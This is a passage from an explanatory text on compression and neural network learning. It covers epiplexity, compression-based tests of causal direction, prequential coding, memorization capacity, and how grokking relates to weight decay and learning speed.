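The loss settled at h bits per row, the lowest value possible when h random bits are missing. To reach this loss, the network had to deduce the missing cells from the part of the final row it had already seen. The computation required grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network tried all 2^h possible starting rows and discarded the ones that didn't match. The number of possible rows is 32 with five hidden cells and about 10^15 with 50. The estimated epiplexity also grew with h, so data with more missing cells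 required a longer model, even though the rule was the same.

The second version could be solved with less computation. Each sequence used eight symbols and had its own random table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The network received part of the table and then the sequence of 512 symbols. It could look up the probabilities where the table was complete, but it had to estimate any missing entries by counting how often one symbol had followed another so far.

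The network's final loss matched the lowest loss possible by combining the two methods. The network learned to look up probabilities before it learned to count. Epiplexity was highest when only part of the table was missing, because the network then needed both methods. The program that generated the sequences had the whole table, so it never counted.

The underlying difference is between producing an example and calculating its probability. To produce one, a program picks the hidden facts z and then writes the text x. To calculate the probability of a text that already exists, a predictor has to take account of every set of hidden facts that could have led to it:

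P(x) = Σ P(x|z) P(z)

The sum usually has far too many terms to compute, so a limited predictor needs a way to estimate the hidden facts from the text. Finzi and colleagues argue that this applies to any model trained to give its data high probability, not only to models that predict one word at a time.

With unlimited computation, such methods wouldn't make the model much longer than the generator, because a short program could try every z. With limited computation, Finzi and colleagues think, but haven't proved, that probably no constant bounds the difference in length, even if the predictor gets more time than the generator had.

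A network can learn more useful information by doing the extra work. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on games from the chess site Lichess in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to infer the moves that might have led to it. The second format left more residual bits and had higher epiplexity, except in runs with little computation.

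They then trained both kinds of network further on two other tasks. The format that gave the position first compressed worse, but the networks trained on it solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

### Estimates for text, chess and images

To apply these definitions to real data, Finzi and colleagues need the length of a trained network in bits. Listing all its weights would overstate that length, so they describe the training run from which a receiver could rebuild the network. Their simpler estimate, based on the prequential code, adds up how far the loss on each item exceeded the final loss. This sum is the area between the training loss curve and its final level.

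The more careful estimate, called requential coding, replaces the real training data with examples generated by a second network, the teacher. Any typical example will do, so the sender doesn't have to use bits to encode the randomness in the examples. The code length is only the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities, measured in bits.

They used this method to compare web text, chess games and small grey images, with networks of up to 160 million parameters and up to 5 billion tokens of each kind of data. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was time-bounded entropy, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. For all three, the model was a tiny part of the two-part code.

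They also extrapolated to a trillion tokens with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of networks of many sizes. For a data set of D tokens and unlimited computation, the simpler estimate of epiplexity becomes

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

where β describes how quickly the loss falls as the training data grow and D₀ is a fitted scale. With their constants, this comes to about 90 billion bits for text and 5 billion for images of 32 by 32 pixels. The remaining code for the text would take about 2.7 trillion bits, so the model would account for roughly 3% of the total.

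These figures are rough. The simpler estimate subtracts one upper limit from another, so the result isn't itself a limit. It is typically several times larger than the careful estimate, though the two usually rank similar data sets in the same order. The careful method gives a valid code but takes 2 to 10 times as long to run. Both depend on how well the researchers chose network sizes and training settings. We can't check the estimates against theory either, because Finzi and colleagues can prove only that some data have an epiplexity that grows with the logarithm of their length, far more slowly than these estimates do.

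A further difficulty is that epiplexity counts every bit in the best model as structure, whether the bit stores a fact, as a table would, or describes a process. If a thousand documents name the winner of an election, the shortest two-part code stores the winner's name in the model, so it counts as structure. Some of the 90 billion bits for text must be stored facts of this kind, but we can't tell from the estimate how many.

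Finzi and colleagues also warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task, because a network may learn a lot of structure that the task doesn't need. In a follow-up study, *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) illustrate this point for a related measure. They note that both ways of estimating epiplexity take too much computation to guide a network at every step of training. They tested a substitute, proposed by other researchers, that rewards a network for spreading information over many independent features.

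Vivekananda and colleagues trained image networks with the stand-in for epiplexity and with an alternative that rewards features a simple observer can predict. The alternative reduced the observer's error on new images by 84%, compared with 19% for the stand-in. But a classifier using the alternative's features identified 3.3% of images correctly, compared with 7.0% for one using the stand-in's features. Both accuracies are very low, and the researchers trained each kind of network only twice. They also did not test epiplexity itself, so it is unclear whether it would have ranked the more useful network higher.

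## Whether the shortest model is a causal one

A model can predict outcomes well and still be wrong about what would happen if someone intervened. A barometer helps a forecaster predict rain, but turning its needle by hand doesn't change the weather. The probabilities with which things occur together are enough to predict outcomes, but predicting the effect of an intervention also requires the direction of cause and effect. Two models that differ in that direction can make identical predictions when no one intervenes.

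### Two directions, one set of probabilities

Suppose that it rains on a quarter of all nights, and that a street is wet on 90% of the mornings after rain and on 10% of the others. A model in the causal direction stores these numbers as P(X) and P(Y|X), where X is rain and Y is a wet street. A model in the reverse direction stores P(Y) and P(X|Y). The street is wet on 30% of mornings, and rain fell before 75% of the wet mornings and 3.6% of the dry ones. Both models give the same joint distribution:

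P(X) P(Y|X) = P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Recording a rainy night and a wet street takes 2 + 0.152 = 2.152 bits in the causal direction and 1.737 + 0.415 = 2.152 bits in the reverse direction. The totals also match for the other three combinations, so the two models have the same cross-entropy on any record.

The causal model and the reverse model give different predictions once someone hoses down the street. According to the causal model, the street is now wet and the chance that it rained last night is still 25%. Read as a causal model, the reverse model would raise that chance to 75%, because it would treat the wet street as a cause of the rain.

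Researchers draw causal models as graphs, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring the arrows' direction, and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a pair of variables with no arrow between them that both point to a third. *Structural Agnostic Modeling* (Kalainathan, Goudet and colleagues, 2018), a paper on learning causal graphs from data, uses this definition. "Rain causes wet streets" and "wet streets cause rain" are Markov equivalent because both graphs connect the same two variables and neither has a v-structure.

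With more variables, prediction can sometimes rule out a graph. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a lamp lights if either coin shows heads. The true graph is a v-structure, with an arrow from each coin to the lamp, and recording all three outcomes takes 2 bits because the coins determine the lamp. A chain from the first coin to the lamp to the second coin can't represent this exactly, and it takes at least 2.19 bits on average. Adding an arrow from the first coin to the second reduces this to 2 bits, but the model then stores seven probabilities, while the v-structure stores six.

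### Why the causal direction might be shorter

In 2010, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf proposed breaking such ties by including the length of the model. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2025) quotes their example, in which a source produces values of X and a machine turns each one into a value of Y. If only the values of X pass from the source to the machine, a description of the source should contain no information about the machine.

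The dropped ball fits this picture. The source is whoever chooses the heights, which are uniform between 0 and 20 metres regardless of g. The machine is the law of fall, which contains g. In the reverse direction, from time to height, both parts contain g. The fall times have a probability density of about gt/20, up to a maximum of √(40/g), and the height is gt²/2. A model that describes the two parts separately has to encode g twice, using about 14 bits each time for the precision that 1,000 drops allow.

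The reverse rule also needs a more complicated description of the scatter. The scatter is 2 milliseconds at every height in the causal direction, but in the reverse direction a 2-millisecond error shifts the inferred height by about 1 centimetre after half a second and 4 centimetres after two seconds.

In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, K, the general claim is that when X causes Y,

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X|Y))

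up to a constant. Tran, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression*, credit this inequality to a 2010 paper by Joris Mooij and others. The reasoning behind it is short. Multiplying the two parts on the right gives the joint distribution, so together they can't be shorter than the shortest description of that distribution. If the two parts on the left share no information, their total length equals that minimum.

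The argument assumes that the two mechanisms are independent in this sense and that no hidden variable causes both X and Y. Even if both assumptions hold, the argument allows ties, and the constant depends on the programming language. For the ball, stating g a second time adds 14 bits to a record of about 3,500, and a different language could easily change the comparison by more than that.

Kalainathan and colleagues give a standard example in which both causal directions are equally simple. Let Y = X + E, where X and E are independent and both follow bell curves with variance 1. Then X also equals Y/2 plus noise that is independent of Y and follows a bell curve with variance ½. The two equations have the same form and the same number of constants.

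The independence assumption can fail even when X does cause Y. In an example from Wendong and colleagues, X has a standard deviation of σ, and Y equals X plus noise with the same standard deviation. The two mechanisms share the constant σ, so Janzing and Schölkopf's rule rejects the true direction. The same could happen when a doctor chooses doses based on her knowledge of how patients respond to them, because the distribution of doses then contains information about the response.

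Hidden causes are a more common problem. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (Tamim, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, gives the example of education and income, which might both depend on family wealth. If the record leaves out wealth, the shortest description links education directly to income. That link may predict incomes well, but it would overstate how much more people would earn if a government paid for extra schooling.

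### How compression does on real causes and effects

Practical methods replace K with the code length of some family of models. Tran and colleagues use a small neural network with 20 hidden units. Given X, the network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for Y. Their code length for Y given X is

−E[log P(Y|X, θ)] + KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

where θ stands for the weights, p is a distribution over weights fixed in advance, q is the distribution after training, and E is an average over q. The first term is the residual. The second is the length of the model, which grows as training moves the weights away from p. The method, COMIC, trains one network in each direction and picks the direction with the shorter code.

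COMIC also encodes the cause, using a standard bell curve after rescaling both variables to have mean 0 and variance 1. After rescaling, this part takes the same number of bits in either direction. COMIC's choice of direction therefore depends entirely on the code for the effect given the cause, and the method never measures whether P(X) is simpler than P(Y). Tran and colleagues warn that the bell curve can bias the method towards causes with a bell-shaped distribution.

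The usual test is the Tübingen collection, which contains real pairs of variables whose causal direction is known, from fields such as meteorology, biology and economics. Tran and colleagues used 99 pairs, weighted so that groups of similar pairs don't dominate the score. They also tested the methods on invented data, including 100 pairs in which Y is a function of X multiplied by random noise. Guessing would get half the pairs right.

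| Method | Model of the effect given the cause | Real pairs correct | Multiplicative-noise pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMIC | Small neural network | 87% | 100% |
| QCCD | Quantile regression | 77% | 99% |
| SLOPE | Fixed set of simple functions | 72% | 7% |
| SLOPPY, light penalty (AIC) | Regression curves | 71% | 4% |
| GPLVM | Gaussian processes | 70% | 100% |
| SLOPPY, heavy penalty (BIC) | Regression curves | 61% | 96% |

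Every method beat guessing on the real pairs, so code length contains some information about causal direction. COMIC's mistakes also tended to occur when the two code lengths were close. Accuracy on the real pairs fell substantially when Tran and colleagues trained the networks on the residual alone, without counting the code length of the weights. The 87% also depends on the size of the network, and fell to 78% with 100 hidden units and 64% with 500.

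Preprints sometimes state the theory more strongly. Tamim writes that the true causal factorisation is "always shorter to describe" than a non-causal one, because in the causal direction the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, while in the reverse direction the noise is mixed with the signal. This explanation fits the dropped ball but not the bell-curve example, where the reverse noise is also independent. Tamim also says that compression alone fails when there are hidden causes.

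The multiplicative-noise results count against the claim more than a tie would, because SLOPE found a shorter code in the wrong direction for 93 of 100 pairs. The two versions of SLOPPY differ in how many bits they add for each constant in the model. With 1,000 observations per pair, AIC adds about 1.4 bits and BIC about 5. Switching from AIC to BIC was enough to raise the score from 4% to 96%, but AIC did better on the real pairs.

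These methods may be poor substitutes for K, but the inequality for K holds only under the assumptions above and only up to a constant. And since nobody can compute K, we can't predict from a claim about K alone which direction will give the shorter description with a practical compressor.

### Many environments with a shared mechanism

The difference in length can be much larger when the data come from several environments. Suppose the street in a second city gets wet and dries in the same way, but it rains there on half the nights. In the causal model, only P(X) changes. In the reverse model, P(Y) rises from 30% to 50%, and the chance that it rained before a wet morning rises from 75% to 90%, so both parts need new numbers.

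Suppose there are ten such cities and each mechanism takes 100 bits to describe. The causal model stores P(Y|X) once and P(X) ten times, for 1,100 bits. The reverse model stores P(Y) and P(X|Y) ten times each, for 2,000 bits. With E environments and b bits per mechanism, the lengths are (E + 1)b and 2Eb, so the causal model saves (E − 1)b bits. This saving grows with the number of environments, whereas the saving from stating g only once was fixed.

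A program could encode the reverse direction in fewer bits by storing P(Y|X) once and calculating P(X|Y) for each city from it, but that program would contain the causal mechanism.

The argument depends on what varies between environments. Medical researchers often choose how many people with and without a disease to recruit, then ask both groups about some past exposure. If ten studies use different proportions, P(disease) differs between them, while P(exposure | disease) can stay the same. The reverse direction, from disease to exposure, then takes 1,100 bits and the causal direction takes 2,000. Janzing and Schölkopf allow for this difficulty by listing selection bias among the reasons to reject every graph.

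Mechanisms may also be only approximately the same. Suppose g is 0.04 metres per second squared higher in one city than in another, a realistic difference between northern Europe and the equator. Using a single value halfway between the two shifts the predicted fall times by about 1.4 milliseconds, which adds about 0.37 bits per drop. Encoding a second value takes about 12 bits, so it shortens the record only after about 33 drops. With fewer drops, the shortest model treats gravity as the same in both cities.

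### Programs that reuse their parts

Wendong and colleagues build a theory on this kind of reuse. They assume that nobody has recorded which variable an intervention changed, or whether there was an intervention at all, and they put no restriction on the probabilities a model can express. Under these conditions, no amount of data can reveal the true graph beyond its Markov equivalence class. They look for the program with the shortest two-part code, rather than the true graph, and examine that program's structure.

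Their main example is a law that applies to many objects. A program could store separate facts about the fall of an apple in Europe and the fall of an iron ball in Asia. Or it could store the rule that something on Earth falls with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, and apply it to both. The second program is shorter if there are enough objects. It also runs in one direction, from "on Earth" to the acceleration, and has no rule for getting the place from the acceleration.

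Wendong and colleagues define "algorithmic causality" so that X causes Y if the selected program has a part that computes Y from X and no part that computes X from Y.

A second example shows why a model's predictions don't reveal whether it reuses a computation. Models A and B both compute the same function f in two contexts. In the first context, A runs a network that computes f, and in the second it follows a stored address back to that network. B has one larger network that handles both contexts without this reuse. Their outputs are identical, so their cross-entropy is too. Only a measure that includes model length can favour A, and the loss used to train language models doesn't include it.

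Three propositions make parts of the theory precise, each for a particular coding scheme. The first compares a model split into mechanisms with a single table of all joint probabilities. Take three variables with eight possible values each, where the first depends on only one of the others and only that dependence changes across ten environments. The single table has 5,120 entries, and the split model has about 700. The split model's entries need more digits to avoid errors when they are multiplied, but at 8 bits per entry in the single table, the totals are still about 41,000 bits for the table and 14,000 for the split model. This reduction comes from splitting the model, and the proposition doesn't compare one causal direction with the other.

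The second proposition concerns how to assign mechanisms to environments. If there are M possible mechanisms and N environments, choosing one separately for each environment takes N log₂ M bits. We can instead choose a set of k mechanisms first, then assign each environment a member of that set. With 18 possible mechanisms and ten environments, the separate choices take 41.7 bits. Choosing a set first takes 18.3 bits if the environments share two mechanisms and 33.2 bits if they share four. If they share seven, it takes 42.6 bits, which is more than choosing separately.

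The third proposition applies the same reasoning to symmetry. If a variable has 1,024 values that fall into four classes, and only the class affects the outcome, a table needs four columns instead of 1,024.

The experiments are small and use invented data. The first had ten environments with ten observations each, and X had two, four or seven different distributions across them. Choosing the model with the smallest residual tended to recover the true number of distributions, and sometimes gave more. Counting the model's length as well favoured simpler models that still fitted well. When there were seven true distributions and more observations per environment, the shortest description used more distributions, in line with the break-even rule. Every candidate model had X as the cause, so this experiment tested how much to share across environments, not the direction of causation.

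The second experiment compared both directions in five environments where Y was a multiple of X plus noise, with X and the noise normally distributed. Within any one environment, the two directions compress the data equally well. Across all five, the causal direction needs eight different constants, because several environments share a slope or a variance, while the reverse direction needs 11, calculated from the same figures. With only ten observations per environment, the shortest descriptions used even fewer constants than the eight that generated the data. Compression can therefore merge different mechanisms when there is too little data for separate constants to shorten the description.

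### A property of the program

Wendong and colleagues state that algorithmic causality is a property of the selected program, not of the data's distribution. Another program could give the same probabilities with its arrows reversed, and no further observations of the same kind would show it to be wrong. They place their theory on the lowest level of computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal knowledge, where a model describes associations but not the effects of actions. They consider Pearl's methods more convincing than their own where randomised experiments are available.

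The selected program also depends on the machine that runs it. Wendong and colleagues use restricted machines so that they can calculate the lengths, but changing a restricted machine can change the lengths by more than a constant. A machine that stores every distribution as a full table gives them all the same length, so length can't favor one causal direction. Their code also marks where the model ends in a way that doubles the length of the model's description, and a more compact code could leave room for more mechanisms.

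They add that the advantage disappears with unlimited data, because the residual then dominates the total. This is true of the average code length per outcome. The causal model of the ten cities saved 900 bits, which over a million outcomes is less than a thousandth of a bit each. The total is still 900 bits shorter, but a method that uses only the average would hardly detect the difference.

### Text as a mixture of environments

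Text comes from many contexts, but it has no labels showing which words describe the environment and which describe a variable that someone changed. Wendong and colleagues suggest that their theory suits this situation better than methods that need such labels. Sentences about falling objects differ in the object, the country and the weather, but the acceleration hardly changes, so a short description of all of them would include the acceleration only once.

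From this they argue that a large but finite network trained on much of the internet has to compress it, and "may have no choice but to learn (algorithmic) causality". The argument is incomplete because, as their own example of models A and B shows, a network that doesn't reuse mechanisms can have exactly the same loss as one that does. They leave open whether language models store and reuse mechanisms. A network could also answer causal questions correctly by repeating causal statements from its training text.

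Text has one advantage over a table of rain and wet streets because it describes interventions. Suppose many stories mention that someone hosed down the street, and later mention whether it had rained the night before. The correct probability of rain is 25%, and a predictor that uses it needs 0.81 bits on average to encode the answer. A predictor that ignores the hose and infers rain from the wet street assigns rain a probability of 75%, and needs 1.60 bits. The model that is right about the intervention therefore has the lower loss, even though the two causal directions had equal loss on ordinary mornings.

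Selective reporting works against this. Newspapers cover crashes far more often than safe journeys, some more so than others. If they choose stories by outcome, the share of crashes varies between newspapers while the causes reported for each kind of outcome stay much the same, as in the medical studies. The shortest description of those reports could then run from outcome to cause.

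## Whether training a network favours the shorter description

The shortest description of a set of events matters for a neural network only if training tends to find it. The usual training loss includes the residual but not the length of the model. For the 1,000 dropped balls, a network that has learned the law of fall still has a loss of about 3,000 bits, while one that has memorized every fall time can reach zero loss on those drops. The training loss therefore favours the table, although the law gives a much shorter full description.

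Counting the information in the weights as part of the loss changes what a network learns. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, trained a network this way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ordinary training could fit even random labels, but with the added term, encoding those labels took as many bits as listing them, and the weights ended up with no information about them. COMIC compares causal directions using the same kind of total, which adds the bits for the model to the bits for the data. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proposes description-length objectives for transformers too, but developers usually train language models without such a term.

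Researchers have suggested several reasons ordinary training might favour short descriptions anyway. The loss on new data already reflects how much a network has to learn, a network has limited room to store a table, and training often includes a penalty on large weights, which is higher for some solutions than for others.

### Coding each item before learning from it

The prequential code transmits data without ever sending the model. Suppose Alice has the labels for 60,000 MNIST digits, and Bob has the images but not the labels. They agree in advance on a network and a training procedure. Alice sends the first few labels as a plain list, and both of them train the network on those. She encodes the next batch with the trained network's probabilities, Bob decodes it, and both train again on everything so far. The total length is

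L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all earlier items)

where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its label. At the end, Bob has all the labels and can rebuild Alice's network, although she never sent him a single weight.

Blier and Ollivier compared this code with others on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes:

| How Alice sends the labels | MNIST (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
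| Plain list | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each, then residual | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Compressed weights, then residual | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Loss that counts the information in the weights | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

Sending a network's weights takes far more bits than listing the labels. But for MNIST, the prequential code needs only 0.07 bits per label, compared with the 3.3 bits needed to list it. Networks with millions of weights can therefore compress their training data, even when the total includes everything the receiver needs to rebuild the weights.

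This description doesn't include the training procedure, however. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, point out that a full description has to add the length of the learning algorithm. If the training script takes 2 kilobytes (an invented figure), that adds 16,000 bits, about four times as many as the compressed MNIST labels. The total is still only a tenth of the length of the plain list of labels.

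For the dropped ball, a network might start at 11 bits per drop and improve steadily to 3 bits over the first 125 drops. Those drops take an average of 4 extra bits each, or 500 in all, so the prequential code for 1,000 drops takes 3,500 bits. If every drop is from a new height, a network that only memorizes past drops needs 11 bits for each, or 11,000 in all. Ranking by loss on fresh data therefore correctly puts the law ahead of the table.

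A developer who trains a language model on each document once also produces a prequential code, because the network predicts each batch before learning from it. Finzi and colleagues used this code for their simpler estimate of epiplexity. But gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, doesn't directly minimize the code's total length. Each step reduces the loss on the current batch, whether by improving a law or by memorizing the batch. How much the step helps with later batches depends on the architecture and the training settings. Developers choose these so that the network learns quickly, which shortens the code.

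It is also unclear how much of the code describes the model. Blier and Ollivier argued that the code must contain the model's description, since Bob ends up with the network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this argument a heuristic, because every bit of the message encodes a label. In that paper, Yang, Shi and colleagues study the regret, which is the prequential code length minus the code length of the same labels under the final network. They prove that if the final network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least the description length of its weights, in a code suited to the networks that the training procedure tends to produce. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, the regret also had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones.

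The theorem gives only an upper limit on the model's length. A network that takes 10,000 drops to find the law of fall has a much larger regret than one that takes 125, though both may end up with the same 500-bit law. The prequential code therefore measures learning speed as well as the model's length.

### Learning within a context

Training directly minimizes a prequential code length when the learning happens within a single sequence. During in-context learning, a network with fixed weights picks up a task from examples in its input. Suppose the input is a list of heights and fall times. After each pair, the network's activations hold an estimate of how height and fall time are related, which the network uses to predict the next time. Elmoznino and colleagues show that the loss summed over the list is the list's prequential code length. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this sum,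 so it favours weights that let the network learn quickly from examples.

A network trained on one list could memorize it. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore trained theirs on many lists, each generated by a different rule, so that memorizing one would not help with the next. In one task the lists followed noisy straight lines, and in another they followed sums of sine waves. In a third, based on the game Mastermind, the network had to infer a hidden eight-digit code from the scores given to random guesses. Specifying the code takes about 21 bits.

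For comparison, they trained networks to predict items that had already appeared in the list, which a network can do by copying. They report that models trained to predict the next item generalized far better than models fitted only to reduce the training error. They also found that networks trained on next-item prediction can fit the data too loosely and can fail on unfamiliar tasks.

Training on a document that reports a hundred falls thus favours a network that can work out the relation from the first few and apply it to the rest. This rewards finding a process model from the document, but the information about falling objects already in the weights could still take the form of a table, a law or a mixture.

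### When the data exceed the network's capacity

A network can't store a table larger than its capacity. To measure that capacity, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues first separated what a network has stored about its particular training data from what it has learned about the process that generated the data (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025). For example, a network that correctly completes "2 to the power of 100 is" might have memorized the number or calculated it.

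Their definition compares the trained network with a reference model that approximates the true distribution of the data. The unintended memorization of a text x is

−log₂ p_ref(x) + log₂ max{p_ref(x), p_net(x)}

where p_ref and p_net are the probabilities from the reference model and the network. If the reference model needs 40 bits for a sentence and the network needs 25, the network has memorized 15 bits about it. If the network needs 45, it has memorized nothing.

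Random data contain no patterns to generalize from, so everything a network learns about them is memorization. Morris and colleagues trained networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so that one sequence contains 704 bits. As they added sequences, each network memorized more until it plateaued at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with 7 million parameters can hold about 36,000 sequences.

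Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average amount of data each parameter held only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the added bits held no extra data. The plateau is a lower limit on what the weights could hold, because gradient descent may not find the best way to use them.

Morris and colleagues then trained networks on web text with duplicates removed. With small data sets, the networks memorized individual passages. As the data set grew to just below a network's capacity, predictions on new text got worse. Once the data exceeded that capacity, unintended memorization fell and predictions on new text improved. This pattern is known as double descent. They suggest this may happen because a network with no room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages.

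But their measure of generalization covers more than process models. For text, the reference model was a network trained on much more data of the same kind. If the reference model has stored the winner of an election, the same fact in the smaller network doesn't count as unintended memorization, even though it's a table entry. A shift from memorization to generalization in this sense could partly be a shift from rare facts to common ones, as Pan and colleagues' theory predicts.

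Large language models have far more training data than they have capacity to store. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. If 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that size, its capacity is about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 tokens. Such a network can't store most of its training text. It may learn a rule instead, but it may also fail to predict some outcomes, so limited capacity favours a process model only if the network can learn one.

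### Weight decay and the cost of a table

Many developers also use weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) Σ w²

Here w stands for each weight and α for the strength of the penalty. This resembles a charge for the model's length. If a code assumes that weights follow a bell curve around zero, the number of bits for a weight grows with its square. (The resemblance is rough, because the penalty ignores how many digits of each weight matter.)

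The best evidence on what this penalty does comes from grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues discovered in small networks trained on arithmetic. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. After much more training, with hardly any training errors left to correct, it starts to get the new examples right.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) bases its explanation on two kinds of circuit, its loose term for a mechanism inside a network. One kind memorizes the training examples and the other computes the general rule. Even after a network gets every training answer right, it can reduce its loss by becoming more confident, which typically takes larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it reaches a given confidence with small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn,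 the network memorizes first, and weight decay then shifts its weights towards the general circuit.

Memorization requires larger weights as training examples are added, because the network has to store each one. A general rule already covers the new examples, so the weights it requires stay the same size. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the rule requires smaller weights than memorization. This critical size is equivalent to the break-even count, but with the size of the weights in place of bits.

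Varma and colleagues tested the theory mainly on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random answers. In these networks, the weights needed for a given confidence grew with the number of examples, but in networks that had learned the rule they did not.

The theory also predicted that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. Varma and colleagues took networks that got every new sum right and continued training them on only part of the data. When that part contained fewer than a certain number of examples, accuracy on the remaining sums fell almost to zero, which they call ungrokking. As they had predicted, the threshold was nearly the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, because the strength doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient. Slow learning can't explain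 the loss of the rule, since the networks already had it when the smaller data set made memorization more efficient.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six settled at intermediate accuracy on new sums long after memorizing the training data, and one of them reached 83%.

This range lay somewhat above the estimated critical size, but even a critical size of several hundred examples would be far more than a short program needs to break even with the table. Each table entry takes 6.8 bits, so a 100-bit program for the same addition would break even at 15 examples. The network's rule is evidently much more complex than the shortest one, at least by the measure that matters in training.

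Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly. They suspect that gradient descent has a bias similar to weight decay's. They also expect realistic tasks to be less clear-cut, because language involves many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) describes how Huang and colleagues (2024) extended the explanation based on competing circuits to networks and data sets of many sizes. Other groups offered alternative explanations that don't rely on the efficiency of circuits, producing delayed generalization by changing the initial weights or the scale of the outputs.

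Song and Ye's own measurements suggest that weight decay speeds up generalization but isn't its only cause. Ten times as much weight decay made networks generalize about three times as fast. If the shrinking of the weights alone set the pace, they should have generalized ten times as fast. For two of six primes, the researchers could also identify the network size at which grokking began without weight decay.

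### Which solution a network learns first

Song and Ye wanted to predict how large a network has to be before it groks. Their main task was division modulo a prime. Modulo 113, for example, 1/2 is 57, because 2 × 57 = 114, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 113. There are 113 × 112 = 12,656 possible questions for this prime, and the networks trained on half of them.

A table of those 6,328 answers takes about 43,300 bits. Song and Ye used random labels to measure the capacity of their small transformers and found 0.785 bits per parameter, so storing the table takes about 55,000 parameters. That capacity is much lower than the one Morris and colleagues found, probably partly because Song and Ye trained with strong weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

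For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that answered nearly all the training and test questions correctly had slightly fewer parameters than the table needs, so they had learned something more compact. Somewhat larger networks had room for the whole table but still learned the rule without a delay, so capacity alone does not decide whether a network memorizes first.

Song and Ye count grokking as consistent only when all ten runs of a network show a delay. At p = 113, a network with about 138,000 parameters, two and a half times as many as the table needs, met this criterion. Its shortest delay was two epochs (passes through the training data).

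Their explanation is that a network memorizes first only if memorizing is faster. They measured the two times separately. T_mem is the number of epochs a network needs to memorize random labels with the same information content as the table. T_gen is the number it needs to answer 99% of the test questions correctly. For primes from 97 to 139, they fitted

T_mem = 2.94 e^(15.5 f)

T_gen = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

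where P is the number of parameters and f is the share of the network's capacity that the table would fill. Larger networks learn both solutions faster, but the time to memorize falls more steeply at first. At p = 113 and 150,000 parameters, the formulas give about 170 epochs for the rule and 870 for the table. At about 240,000 parameters, both take around 100 epochs.

The size at which the measured times crossed was a good predictor of the size at which consistent grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988 over ten primes. It was a better predictor than the size at which the table fits. But grokking typically began about 32% below the crossing, and the fitted formulas were further off, as they were for the network with 138,000 parameters. Part of the correlation also comes from the method, because Song and Ye calculated both T_gen and the delay from the same record of test accuracy.

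A stronger test is whether the formulas work for primes that Song and Ye didn't use to fit them. The table grows slightly faster than p², so a larger prime makes memorizing slower at every network size, while the time to learn the rule falls a little. Beyond p ≈ 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), the two formulas no longer cross, and networks of every size should learn the rule before they memorize the table.

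The results fit the trend but not the exact boundary. Song and Ye found no network size with consistent grokking at 193, 197 or 199, but they found five such cases at 173, 181 and 191, where the formulas predict none. At 197, one network size showed a delay of one or two epochs in eight of ten runs. In a separate set of runs, the measured times also crossed for six primes above 168.

Grokking returned when the table was smaller, as the theory predicts. At p = 197, networks trained on 40% of the questions instead of half grokked consistently from about 760,000 parameters. With 30%, consistent grokking began at about 210,000 parameters.

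The networks had also learned some of the structure of division. In ten trained networks, removing four to nine components tied to the arithmetic of remainders reduced median accuracy from 99.5% to 53.4%. Keeping only those components gave a median accuracy of 94.0%. There is no reason to expect a network that stored a plain table of answers to depend on so few components.

All of this evidence comes from small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. The gap between the crossing and the onset changed with the training settings, so each new setting needs its own calibration. Tests with different depths and initial weights were inconclusive. The main experiments all used strong weight decay, so they can't separate the effect of learning speed from a bias towards efficient circuits.

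### How length and speed work together

On this evidence, description length and learning speed both determine whether a network learns a table or a rule. Speed has more influence on which solution the network reaches first, and length has more influence on which one remains if training continues on the same data. Length alone can't easily explain why a network memorizes before it generalizes, and speed alone can't explain ungrokking.

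A table's length also affects how long a network takes to memorize it. In Song and Ye's formula, that time grows exponentially with the share of the network's capacity that the table would fill. A network can therefore learn a rule instead of memorizing a long table, even when it has plenty of capacity for the table.

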